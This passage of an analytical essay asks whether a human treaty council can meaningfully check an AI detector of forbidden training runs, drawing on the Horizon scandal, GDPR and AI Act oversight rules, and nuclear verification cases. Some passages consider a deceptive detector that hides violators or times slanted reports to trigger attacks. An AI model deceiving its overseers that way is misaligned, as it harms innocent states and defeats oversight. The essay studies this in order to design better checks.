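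Merel Ekelhof raised a different problem in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Modern armed forces spread control of an attack across many people. A pilot may drop a bomb on coordinates that others chose and checked days earlier, without being able to see what is there, so asking whether the pilot had meaningful control misses most of the decision. Likewise, council members might not need to know much about a site if inspectors or technical staff have examined the evidence independently and the council knows what they found. Their lack of knowledge would matter a great deal if every earlier step also relied on the detector.

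### Where the comparison with treaty enforcement fails

The most obvious difference is time, since these tests were designed for operators with minutes or seconds to decide. A council that receives about 20 reports a year could spend more than two weeks on each, even if it took them one at a time. The accused state can also answer the charge, unlike the target of a missile. An arrangement that Sharkey would rightly reject for a weapon might therefore be acceptable for enforcing a treaty.

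Many penalties are also reversible. Suppose the council in the running example pauses work at the 19 sites that the detector reports and sends inspectors to all of them. If the inspectors take two weeks and make no mistakes, the ten innocent sites resume work after losing two weeks. That delay is expensive, but nobody can reverse the deaths caused by a mistaken strike. It seems reasonable to demand less human control over a short pause than over a permanent penalty.

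Some enforcement actions are hard to reverse, however. A council can lift sanctions only if enough of its members agree, and a rival may want to keep them in place. Inspectors can't forget a laboratory's secrets once they have seen them. And if enforcers bomb a data centre, they are using force themselves, so the laws of war apply to them directly and not just by analogy with weapons.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is, because that would deny the victim's dignity. This argument has little bearing on a fine or a suspended licence. The practical worry that humans will approve a machine's mistakes still applies, as does the question of who is responsible for them.

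In other respects a treaty council's task is harder than an officer's. Rules about weapons can usually treat holding fire as the safe choice, and the laws of war require attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when in doubt. A treaty council has no equally safe choice, because if it doesn't act when in doubt, a violator may finish a forbidden training run. An army can also choose, test and modify its own weapons, while a council may have to rely on a detector that its members' rivals helped to build.

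## How courts and statutes tell a human decision from a formality

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Software faults made some branches appear short of money. The Post Office accused the sub-postmasters who ran them of theft or false accounting, and prosecuted many of them itself. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) puts the number of wrongful convictions in the hundreds. The BBC counts more than 900 people wrongly accused, and The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports about 1,000 wrongful prosecutions. Some of the accused went to prison. In 2024 Parliament took the very unusual step of quashing convictions by statute instead of leaving each person to appeal.

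### One source behind every human check

Horizon was accounting software, not AI, and it could not punish anyone. Auditors visited the branch, investigators interviewed the sub-postmaster and prosecutors decided whether to bring charges. Unless the accused pleaded guilty, a jury reached a verdict. A judge sentenced those who were convicted. Any of these people could have stopped a case, but nearly all of them relied on Horizon's figures.

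Suppose three stages of review each catch half of all false accusations. If their judgements are independent, one false accusation in eight gets through. If all three read the same printout and look for the same warning signs, half get through, because the second and third stages catch only what the first has already caught. A treaty could have this weakness if it sent each violation report to a technical panel, the council and an appeal body in turn, and all three worked from the detector's file.

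Some of the apparent confirmation came from the accused. Many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a charge of theft, and each plea made Horizon look more reliable. A small state that accepted a fine to avoid sanctions would likewise make a false violation report look correct.

Deference to a computer explains only part of the scandal. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded that a number of senior people at the Post Office knew, or at least should have known, that Horizon could make errors. The courts were therefore relying on both the software and an institution that had reasons to defend it. A treaty council would be in a similar position if the detector's developer or a member state knew about a fault and didn't disclose it.

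### The presumption that computers work

English law made it harder for the accused to challenge computer evidence. From 1984, a prosecutor using a computer's records as evidence had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this rule. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If the accused can show that the software may have been faulty, whoever is relying on its records must prove that it was working properly.

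As Computer Weekly points out, people without access to the system are unlikely to have the evidence needed to rebut the presumption. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the error logs and the records of known bugs. Before the sub-postmaster Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her defence repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data and got little of it. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

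Unlike Misra, an accused government would have its own records of what happened at the site. But it might know nothing about how the detector produced its result. If the law presumed the detector to be correct, the government would then have to find a fault in a system it could not examine.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. It wanted any change to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but not evidence that a device only records, such as a text message or a breathalyser reading. Under that distinction, the presumption would still apply to a power meter's reading from a data centre, but not to an AI's conclusion that the site broke the limit. The boundary is not entirely convincing, since a breathalyser also has to calculate its result. The ministry's main worry was that a broad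 change might disrupt the courts, because computer evidence appears in so many prosecutions.

PROBabLE Futures (2025), a team of academics studying AI in criminal justice, proposed putting the burden on the prosecution and scrutinizing more complex systems more closely. In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a minister had told peers that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, said that criminal justice in those countries still functioned. His impression was that the minister meant to act through court rules instead of legislation. The amendment's sponsor withdrew it, which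 left the presumption in place.

Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how a person could contest a computer's error without proper access to the system. Court rules could address that by requiring disclosure, even if the presumption stays. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, described the convictions that arose from Capture, an earlier Post Office program that ran on individual computers. Fewer than 30 such cases were under consideration, and according to Parallel Parliament, he complained that the Post Office was opposing the first to reach the Court of Appeal. The dispute continued in June, when an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe, as Flinders (2026) reported in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*. In July, Williams (2026) wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the remaining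 five volumes of his inquiry report were still some months from completion.

### Clerks who almost never disagreed

Nobody recorded how often Post Office investigators rejected Horizon's figures, but Poland did record how often clerks rejected the results of a system that sorted unemployed people. From 2014, job centre clerks interviewed claimants and entered their answers into a computer, which assigned each person one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the claimant could get. People with the third profile, whom the system rated as furthest from finding work, could get very little.

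Clerks had the power to change the computer's choice, but Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. Possible reasons included lack of time, worry about how supervisors would react and a belief that the computer was objective. The first two are workplace pressures that could lead a clerk to accept the computer's choice without any special faith in machines.

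A low override rate doesn't by itself prove rubber-stamping, but it does limit how many errors the clerks can have caught. If a share *w* of classifications is wrong and clerks override a share *r* of all classifications, the catch rate cannot be higher than

*r*/*w*

If 5% of the Polish classifications were wrong, the clerks caught at most about 12% of the errors, even if every change was correct. If only 0.5% were wrong, they could have caught all of them. Nobody knows the true error rate, partly because people haven't agreed on how to decide which profile a person should have had. The override rate also doesn't measure any influence clerks had earlier, since a clerk who thought the computer would get a case wrong could have asked the questions differently.

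In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme because a ministerial regulation, rather than a statute, set out what data the job centres could collect. The ruling therefore did not settle whether the clerks had been making decisions. The government abandoned profiling the following year.

### When producing a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses that question more directly. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

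The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by adding a human who approves whatever the computer produces. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to lenders. A person who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it made no decisions, because the lender had decided whether to grant the loan.

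The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges also saw that SCHUFA's argument would leave a gap in the law, because the duty to explain the score to the applicant would fall on the lender, which didn't know how it worked, rather than on SCHUFA, which did.

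This comes close to a legal definition of de facto control. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as applying even when the person responsible has both formal and substantive power to decide, provided the score decisively shapes the outcome in practice. If the same test applied to the running example, a detector whose reports nearly always led to inspections would count as deciding on inspections, even though only the council can order one. It might not count as deciding on sanctions if the council imposed them only after inspectors had gathered their own evidence.

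The court's test differs from the idea of de facto control because a decision-maker can draw strongly on a score without approving it blindly. Even a careful council would agree with nearly every report from a very accurate detector. The SCHUFA test is useful for deciding who owes an explanation, but less useful for identifying a rubber stamp.

The other difference is that the test applies only to people the system has assessed, as SCHUFA had scored the applicant. Like most of the tests from the weapons debate, it therefore hardly covers selection, because a council has nothing to draw on for a site that the detector never reports.

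The judgment also affects who is responsible for a mistake. By treating the score as the decision, the court put legal duties on the organisation that understood the system. The Three Mile Island operators and the verdict-only council show the danger of holding only the nearest humans responsible. An equivalent treaty rule would require the detector's developer to explain a report to the accused state.

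The obvious objection is secrecy, and the court has addressed a version of it. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see. A treaty could use a similar arrangement for sealed audits if rival states could agree on who would inspect the information.

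### What counts as meaningful involvement

The court's test starts with the score's influence, whereas regulators have concentrated on what the human does. According to *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, European regulators hold that human involvement must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

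That test is easier to apply to a job description than to a particular decision. The Polish clerks had the authority to change a profile and presumably knew enough about the job market to judge one, but they almost never changed one. The verdict-only council also has authority, and its members may be experts. But they can't use their expertise on a report that contains only a yes or a no, so competence has to include access to information the person can assess.

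In a 2025 case about the Austrian employment service's system for scoring jobseekers, an Austrian court looked more closely at the process surrounding the decision. According to Shoosmiths, several features counted against treating that process as solely automated. The service trained its advisers to make independent assessments, routinely had people scrutinise the results and kept records. Advisers discussed the results with jobseekers, who could also ask for an independent review. Most of these features belong to the institution rather than the individual adviser, which makes them easier for a court to verify. They are still only indirect evidence, because an adviser can attend the training, hold the discussion and then approve the score regardless.

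The United Kingdom has since written the regulators' idea into statute. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). Ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. This power could make the law clearer, but it also lets a government declare a weak check sufficient.

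The same Act makes solely automated decisions easier to use. Under the old rule, they were lawful only within the exceptions in Article 22. The new rule keeps similar restrictions mainly for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. It otherwise allows full automation as long as people can get information, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Shoosmiths point out that the old rule gave organisations an incentive to include a human in the process, and that this incentive largely disappears. Some of those humans did useful work, but others may have been there mainly to keep the process outside Article 22. An organisation that no longer needs a human for that purpose can at least be open about what the computer decides.

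Under all these rules, it is still hard to prove that a human actually made a given decision, and Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider. Outsiders would have the same difficulty with the two councils that approve ten true reports.

### The AI Act's duty of awareness

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, tries to improve the human check itself. It applies its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, policing and asylum cases. Article 14 requires their developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act defines as a possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

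An extra rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches a passer-by's face to a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate, and those are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm. Two confirmations also give less protection than they appear to if both people look at the same blurred image beside the same computer-generated score, which is in effect the position Horizon's many reviewers were in.

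These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law. So there is no record yet of how well Article 14 works. The Act excludes AI used only for national security, so Article 14 would not govern a treaty detector used only for that purpose. Negotiators looking for a model clause would probably still start with it.

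All three councils described earlier already have the power to disregard outputs, but that power doesn't help a member who cannot tell which reports are wrong.

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticise the duty of awareness. As far as they know, the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and its drafting history doesn't explain why it names only automation bias. The duty falls on the provider, who controls the software, the interface and the instructions. But the bias arises when people use the system, and the deploying organisation controls some of its most important causes, including workload, training and whether anyone holds staff to account. The Act requires deployers to choose overseers with suitable competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias in this duty. They argue that the duty should cover the bias anyway, because the two articles only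 make sense together.

They also expect some providers to try to meet the duty by only adding a warning to the instructions. There is little evidence that a warning would be enough. In the experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, a similar explanation increased people's trust. Staff reportedly relied on Maven to flag outdated intelligence, which it didn't do, and a general warning wouldn't have told them that. Changing the workload or the interface might reduce errors without making anyone more aware of their own bias, but Article 14 doesn't clearly require such changes.

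One could reply that Article 14 as a whole demands *effective* oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier rely on this when they argue that the duty should be read as requiring measures that work, not only notices. They want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty becomes stricter as knowledge improves. The most rigorous version would test each oversight arrangement for automation bias before anyone relied on it, but they doubt that legislators would accept the cost for every high-risk system. The cost would matter much less for a treaty with one detector and one council.

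Enforcing the duty would be difficult even on a generous reading. Unbiased people also make mistakes, so one bad decision rarely shows bias. A court would need evidence from many decisions or an expensive reconstruction. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical option for now. An expert could check what the overseers had learned about the bias, or look at time stamps for signs of inattention.

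A court would also have to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which the provider of an AI that selects candidates for job interviews promises that any group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the most successful group's. The AI picks four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which breaks the promise, but a difference of one person may not convince a manager or a judge that anything unfair happened. If the manager accepts the AI's list, nobody can easily tell whether this was automation bias or a reasonable judgement. The same problem would arise under a treaty whenever members disagreed about what counted as a forbidden training run.

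A strict duty could also lead overseers to reject too much of a system's output, because a provider worried about fines might design the system to present its output as doubtful. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as power doesn't shift to machines. That choice is defensible for a loan or job application, where the applicant can often try elsewhere, but harder to defend in a treaty, where rejecting a report also carries risk.

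### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies cause harm by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, since a human will supposedly correct the mistakes, and by letting governments and developers blame that human when something goes wrong.

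Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The first part of his argument is more convincing in some settings than in others. The bail judges whose overrides made decisions worse support it, but the hotline and child-protection workers described earlier show that people can provide useful oversight under some conditions. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an effective overseer needs the power to affect what the system does, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The verdict-only council lacks access to the relevant facts, however conscientious its members are.

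Laux offered a different reply in a 2024 article. He accepted that individual overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives, and proposed designing their institutions on the assumption that they can't simply be trusted. His principles include requiring overseers to give reasons, limiting their terms of office, having them decide collectively and letting others review their decisions. This only partly answers Green, because the courts that heard the Horizon cases already had reasoned judgments, juries and appeals. Those safeguards began to work only after sub-postmasters had obtained evidence beyond the Post Office's own account of its system.

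The claim about legitimacy is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on how well people perform. The claim is that the promise of a human check will lead governments to accept systems they would otherwise refuse. Splitting detection from enforcement is meant to have this effect, since states might agree to an AI detector because a council of their own representatives has the last word. That is a good reason to agree if the council can judge the detector's reports well. If it can't, the states will have given the detector more influence than they intended, and an innocent state that the council penalises will find it harder to object, because its government agreed to the procedure and a human vote confirmed the result.

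Green's demand for evidence beforehand is more useful than abandoning the human check. Before the scheme began, Poland could have given its clerks a sample of deliberately wrong profiles and counted how many they changed. Abandoning the check would not solve the problem, since a government may use an algorithm anyway, and Article 22 at least gives people something to invoke in court.

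## Arms control inspectorates that report and leave judgement to states

International inspectorates have kept detection separate from enforcement for decades. Their staff gather and report evidence, and governments decide whether a state has broken the rules and what to do about it. Like the council in the running example, these governments must decide whether to accept findings they did not make, although AI does not write the reports.

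### The nuclear test ban's data centre

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It needs nine more ratifications to enter into force, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already monitors the world for tests. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the 321 planned stations had qualified for service by the end of 2025. Most of them record vibrations in the ground, the oceans or the air. CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* explains how a data centre in Vienna handles these recordings:

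1. Software examines each station's record for disturbances and measures their time, size and direction.
2. More software works out which signals from different stations belong to the same event and estimates its location. States receive three automatic lists, the last of them within six hours.
3. Analysts review every event on the third list. They delete false events, correct locations and search for events that the software missed. The result is a reviewed bulletin.
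4. Software screens the bulletin by agreed criteria and removes events that look natural. An earthquake far deeper than anyone can drill, for instance, cannot be a bomb.
5. Each state judges for itself whether any event was a nuclear test.

Vibrations alone can't show that an explosion was nuclear, so other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

The analysts don't simply approve the software's lists. Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, in *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO*, count 1.27 million automatic events between 1999 and 2023 but only 760,000 in the reviewed bulletins, so at least 40% of the automatic events dropped out. Some of these were probably real but recorded too weakly for the bulletin, which requires signals from at least three primary stations. Software that needs this much correction also keeps people alert, while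 a nearly perfect detector might not. At least 20% of the workload already exceeds the unit's capacity, and the target for issuing a bulletin is ten days and is planned to fall to two days once the treaty is in force.

The three-station rule filters events, and the screening in step 4 filters them again. Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, in *Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB*, expect the screening software to remove about 32% of the bulletin's events as natural or non-nuclear. Another 35% are below magnitude 3.5, the smallest the software assesses, 19% lack enough data, and 14% are tested but can't be ruled out. In a typical year with 35,000 events, about 24,000 therefore stay on the screened list, only about 5,000 of them because the software tested them and couldn't rule them out.

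The list is long because the software removes an event only when there is positive evidence that it was harmless. The organisation's working group on verification decided against using one available measure, which compares two kinds of seismic wave, because it might screen out a real explosion. The designers chose to tolerate many false alarms to miss fewer violations.

States also don't have to accept the selection. The treaty entitles them to all the data, raw and processed (CTBTO, 2023). They can ask the data centre to screen events by their own criteria or to run software they supply. The centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements", which remain the responsibility of states. In practice, 117 subscribers receive the reviewed bulletin by email and only 15 receive the screened one, so most seem to prefer the unscreened list. Villagrán and colleagues point out that the training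 courses for national staff leave out screening, so some subscribers may not know what the screened list offers.

A right to the data helps only states that can analyse it. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* acknowledges that some member states lack the staff or technical capacity to run a national data centre, though the organisation offers them software and training. Belgium is one of the states that check the data. According to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Summary of activities in 2023*, its experts reviewed 463 radioactivity measurements that year to assess detections flagged in Vienna. They judged most of the detections irrelevant and found no clear sign of a nuclear explosion in the rest.

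### A faint signal from western China

A recent dispute shows that a state that looks beyond the standard bulletins can act on a signal they would leave out. On 6 February 2026 an American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating the test ban. Another official put the magnitude at 2.75, too small for the screening software to assess. An expert told the American broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2026), that only one station had recorded the signal, which would also have kept it out of the reviewed bulletin.

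Within days, the monitors went from a statement that sounds like an all-clear to one that leaves open whether there was a nuclear test. On 6 February CTBTO (2026) stated that its system had picked up nothing at that time that matched a nuclear test. On 17 February CTBTO (2026) reported "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", and said that nobody could confidently assess their cause from this data alone. Both statements can be true, because the system can identify tests only above roughly 500 tonnes of TNT and these events were far smaller.

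American officials were much more certain. One saw "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion, according to The Annapurna Express' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute a test, and CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way. China called the accusation a pretext for the United States to resume nuclear testing, which President Trump had announced the previous October.

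The treaty allows on-site inspections that might settle such a question, but only once it is in force and only if at least 30 of the 51 states on its executive council agree. For now, the two governments have to deal with each other directly. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), quoting the Wall Street Journal, describes quiet talks on the subject in September. The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026) reports that the United States set off an underground chemical explosion that same month to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests.

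Access to information beyond the bulletins therefore weakens premise 3, at least for states with the skill and motive to search it. Those states may still disagree about what they find.

### The atomic agency's chain of reports

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Under its Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* describes the Board's formal finding as a separate step. The Board then calls on the state to correct the non-compliance and reports it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision.

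The inspectors and the Director General select the facts that governments judge. The Director General usually reports what inspectors found and what they could not establish, and leaves the Board to decide whether this is non-compliance. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance in the agency's history up to that year.

### Iraq, 2002 to 2003

In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously gave Iraq a final opportunity to show that it had given up its weapons of mass destruction. A UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear inspections.

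In January 2003 Blix told the Council about a discrepancy in Iraq's records. Iraq had declared that it used up 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. The missing 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and Blix described this quantity as "unaccounted for". The phrase described a gap between two documents. The bombs might have been in a warehouse, Iraq might have destroyed them without keeping proof, or a clerk might have miscounted. In February Blix warned, "One must not jump to the conclusion that they exist," but added that he could not exclude the possibility.

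Some governments treated the lack of proof that Iraq had destroyed its weapons as a sign that it still had them. President George W. Bush did so in a speech to Congress, where he listed the quantities that Iraq had failed to account for. His secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that, by a conservative estimate, Iraq had at least 100 tons of chemical agent. On 7 March the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and Blix said that the remaining work would take months. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded on 20 March. In 2004 an American-led survey team, which had found only old, scattered munitions, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

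The invading governments did close to the opposite of rubber-stamping. They used the alarming part of the inspectors' reports, added intelligence of their own that turned out to be wrong, and rejected the request for more time. France and Germany had the same reports and argued for more inspections. If every government had deferred to the inspectors, the inspections would have continued. Like the bail judges who overrode accurate risk scores, the invading governments used their own judgement and did worse than if they had followed the reports.

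The wording of the reports probably mattered, since "unaccounted for" is easy to read as "hidden". But it is hard to tell whether the phrase persuaded anyone or only gave an argument to governments that had already made up their minds.

### Iran, June 2025

On 31 May 2025 the IAEA sent its member states a critical report on Iran. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to the Kyabram Free Press. The resolution's main ground, as quoted by the newspaper, was Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities. This was the first non-compliance finding against Iran in 20 years. Iran called the resolution political and announced a new uranium enrichment site the same day (Michigan Public, 2025). Israel began bombing Iranian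 nuclear facilities on 13 June, and the United States joined on 22 June.

The agency had told governments that it could not establish whether Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful. As with Iraq's missing bombs, the inspectors were reporting what they did not know. Rafael Grossi, the Director General, told CNN after the bombing began that the agency had no proof of "a systematic effort to move into a nuclear weapon".

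Iran's foreign ministry blamed Grossi, claiming that a biased report had given Western governments their resolution and made the agency a partner in the war. The order of events fits that claim. The report may have made the attack easier to justify, and possibly affected its timing, but it is unlikely to have been the reason for it. Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and first planned the attack for April. Rumours of an imminent attack were already circulating on the day of the vote, and President Trump's 60-day deadline for negotiations had just run out.

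The American government didn't simply defer to its own experts either. In March the director of national intelligence testified that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When reporters reminded Trump of this in June, he said he didn't care.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council 15 months later, on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). China and Russia again voted against, joined by Niger. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's impartiality (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By then the agency could see less than before. Iran had cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites after an earlier resolution in November 2025 (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

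### Selective use instead of deference

In these cases, governments with their own intelligence services and interests picked out the parts of the reports that suited them, whereas Premise 2 holds that enforcers act on reports by default. The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored both Iran resolutions, and China and Russia opposed both, although every member of the Board could read the agency's reports.

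States can also use reports selectively by ignoring those about their friends. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, draw on a database of 33 arms control treaties and observe that states tend not to demand a formal challenge inspection when a great power backs the suspected violator. The Open Nuclear Network (2024) studied the test ban's procedure for asking a state to explain a suspicious event and warned that governments could use it for goals "virtuous or cynical".

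This weakens the objection to splitting detection from enforcement, because the detector has much less control if governments decide for their own reasons. But a deceptive detector could still exploit those reasons. In the running example, a penalty might need eight votes on a 15-member council, while a government that already wants to bomb a rival's data centre needs only a report that makes the attack look justified. If a deceptive detector could supply that report at the right moment, it would not have to persuade the council.

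Iraq and Iran are famous cases because they ended in war, but they are not typical. The agency usually concludes that a state's declared material is where it should be, and governments seldom challenge that conclusion. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq could visit only the sites that Iraq had declared, and they found no violation there while Iraq was running a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments may dispute accusations but still accept an all-clear, and this pattern would do the most to help a detector hide violators.

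### If only the machine could see

The governments in these cases could be selective partly because they had other sources, or at least claimed to. An AI that monitored 1,000 data centres might see far more than any intelligence service, and a government that disagreed with it would have little evidence to offer.

This would not make governments with a stake in the case defer. The American and Chinese governments were both certain about the Chinese signal, though the evidence was too thin for independent experts to reach a conclusion. Governments with no stake are the most likely to defer, and their votes could be enough to decide the outcome. Suppose five of the council's 15 members always protect the accused state, five always want to penalise it, and the other five follow the detector because they can't check it. Ten members then vote for a penalty when the detector reports a violation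 and only five when it doesn't, so the outcome always follows the detector's report even though two thirds of the council ignore it.

The uncommitted members might abstain instead, as 11 did in the first vote on Iran. The detector's report would then have no influence. If a penalty needs eight votes in favour, it would fail, and if it needs only a majority of the votes cast, the two blocs would tie.

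The test ban treaty's solution is to give every state the raw data. This is harder to do for AI because records of what a data centre computes reveal far more to a rival than records of ground movements do.

### Satellites and AI in place of inspectors

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and Russia had stopped admitting inspectors years earlier. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists and Princeton University, Morić and Korda (2025) propose replacing on-site inspections with satellites. The two countries would keep the old limits and resume exchanging data. One country could choose a missile silo and a time, and the other would have to open the silo's door for a passing satellite. AI would help detect, classify and count bombers in the images, and a joint body would settle disputes.

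Matthew Gault discussed the idea in the February 2026 WIRED article "AI Is Here to Replace Nuclear Treaties. Scared Yet?" In an excerpt in a Carnegie Endowment digest, Gault calls it a stopgap and a "bold and weird path forward". Under the plan, AI has the fairly modest job of finding and counting objects, while people choose which silos to open, interpret unclear images and negotiate over anything suspicious.

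Some images remain unclear however good the software is. In one commercial photograph of a submarine with its hatches open, Morić and Korda could not tell whether five bumps were missile canisters or protective seals. A satellite can't distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, so it can set only an upper limit on the number of warheads. Morić and Korda accept that their scheme would at first detect cheating less reliably than one with on-site inspections, but they add that inspections rarely uncover violations directly and that a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better warning sign. Judging whether a refusal is suspicious is a task for diplomats rather than for image-recognition software.

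Governments can publish commercial satellite images, unlike secret intelligence or sealed audits. Outsiders can then check the claim, as they could not check most of Powell's evidence in 2003. Outsiders can also use the images to find things that governments have kept to themselves. Korda (2026), in *Eyes in the Sky*, recalls that independent researchers discovered 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. Morić and Korda think the American government probably already knew about many of the silos that such researchers have revealed. Under an AI treaty, satellites could help find unregistered data centres, but they can't show what a registered one is computing.

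Andersson Sundén and colleagues go further in their proposal for an AI treaty. Because governments won't accuse a violator with powerful friends, the researchers want unusual computing activity to trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without a state having to request it. They recognise that judging AI is harder than looking for a banned chemical, since inspectors would have to decide whether a capability is dangerous. They leave open how sensitive the trigger should be. They would address selective use by removing a human decision, which gives the detector more power, but only to start an inspection, not to impose a penalty. With the error rates used earlier, inspectors would visit about 19 of the 1,000 sites, ten of them innocent. Governments could not stop a visit, whether to protect an ally or because they had good reason to doubt the report.

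## Ways to make the human check real

The right remedy depends on whether a council believes the detector too readily (deference), never hears about half the violators (selection), or reads about them in slanted terms (framing). Researchers have tested remedies for deference in many experiments, but the remedies for selection and framing rest more on arithmetic and theory.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

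People may defer less if they have to think about a case before they see the machine's answer. Psychologists call this *cognitive forcing*. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, made suggestions. Some participants saw each suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Under the forcing designs, they had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it. The results when the AI was wrong were:

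| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| AI with an explanation | 64% | 8% |
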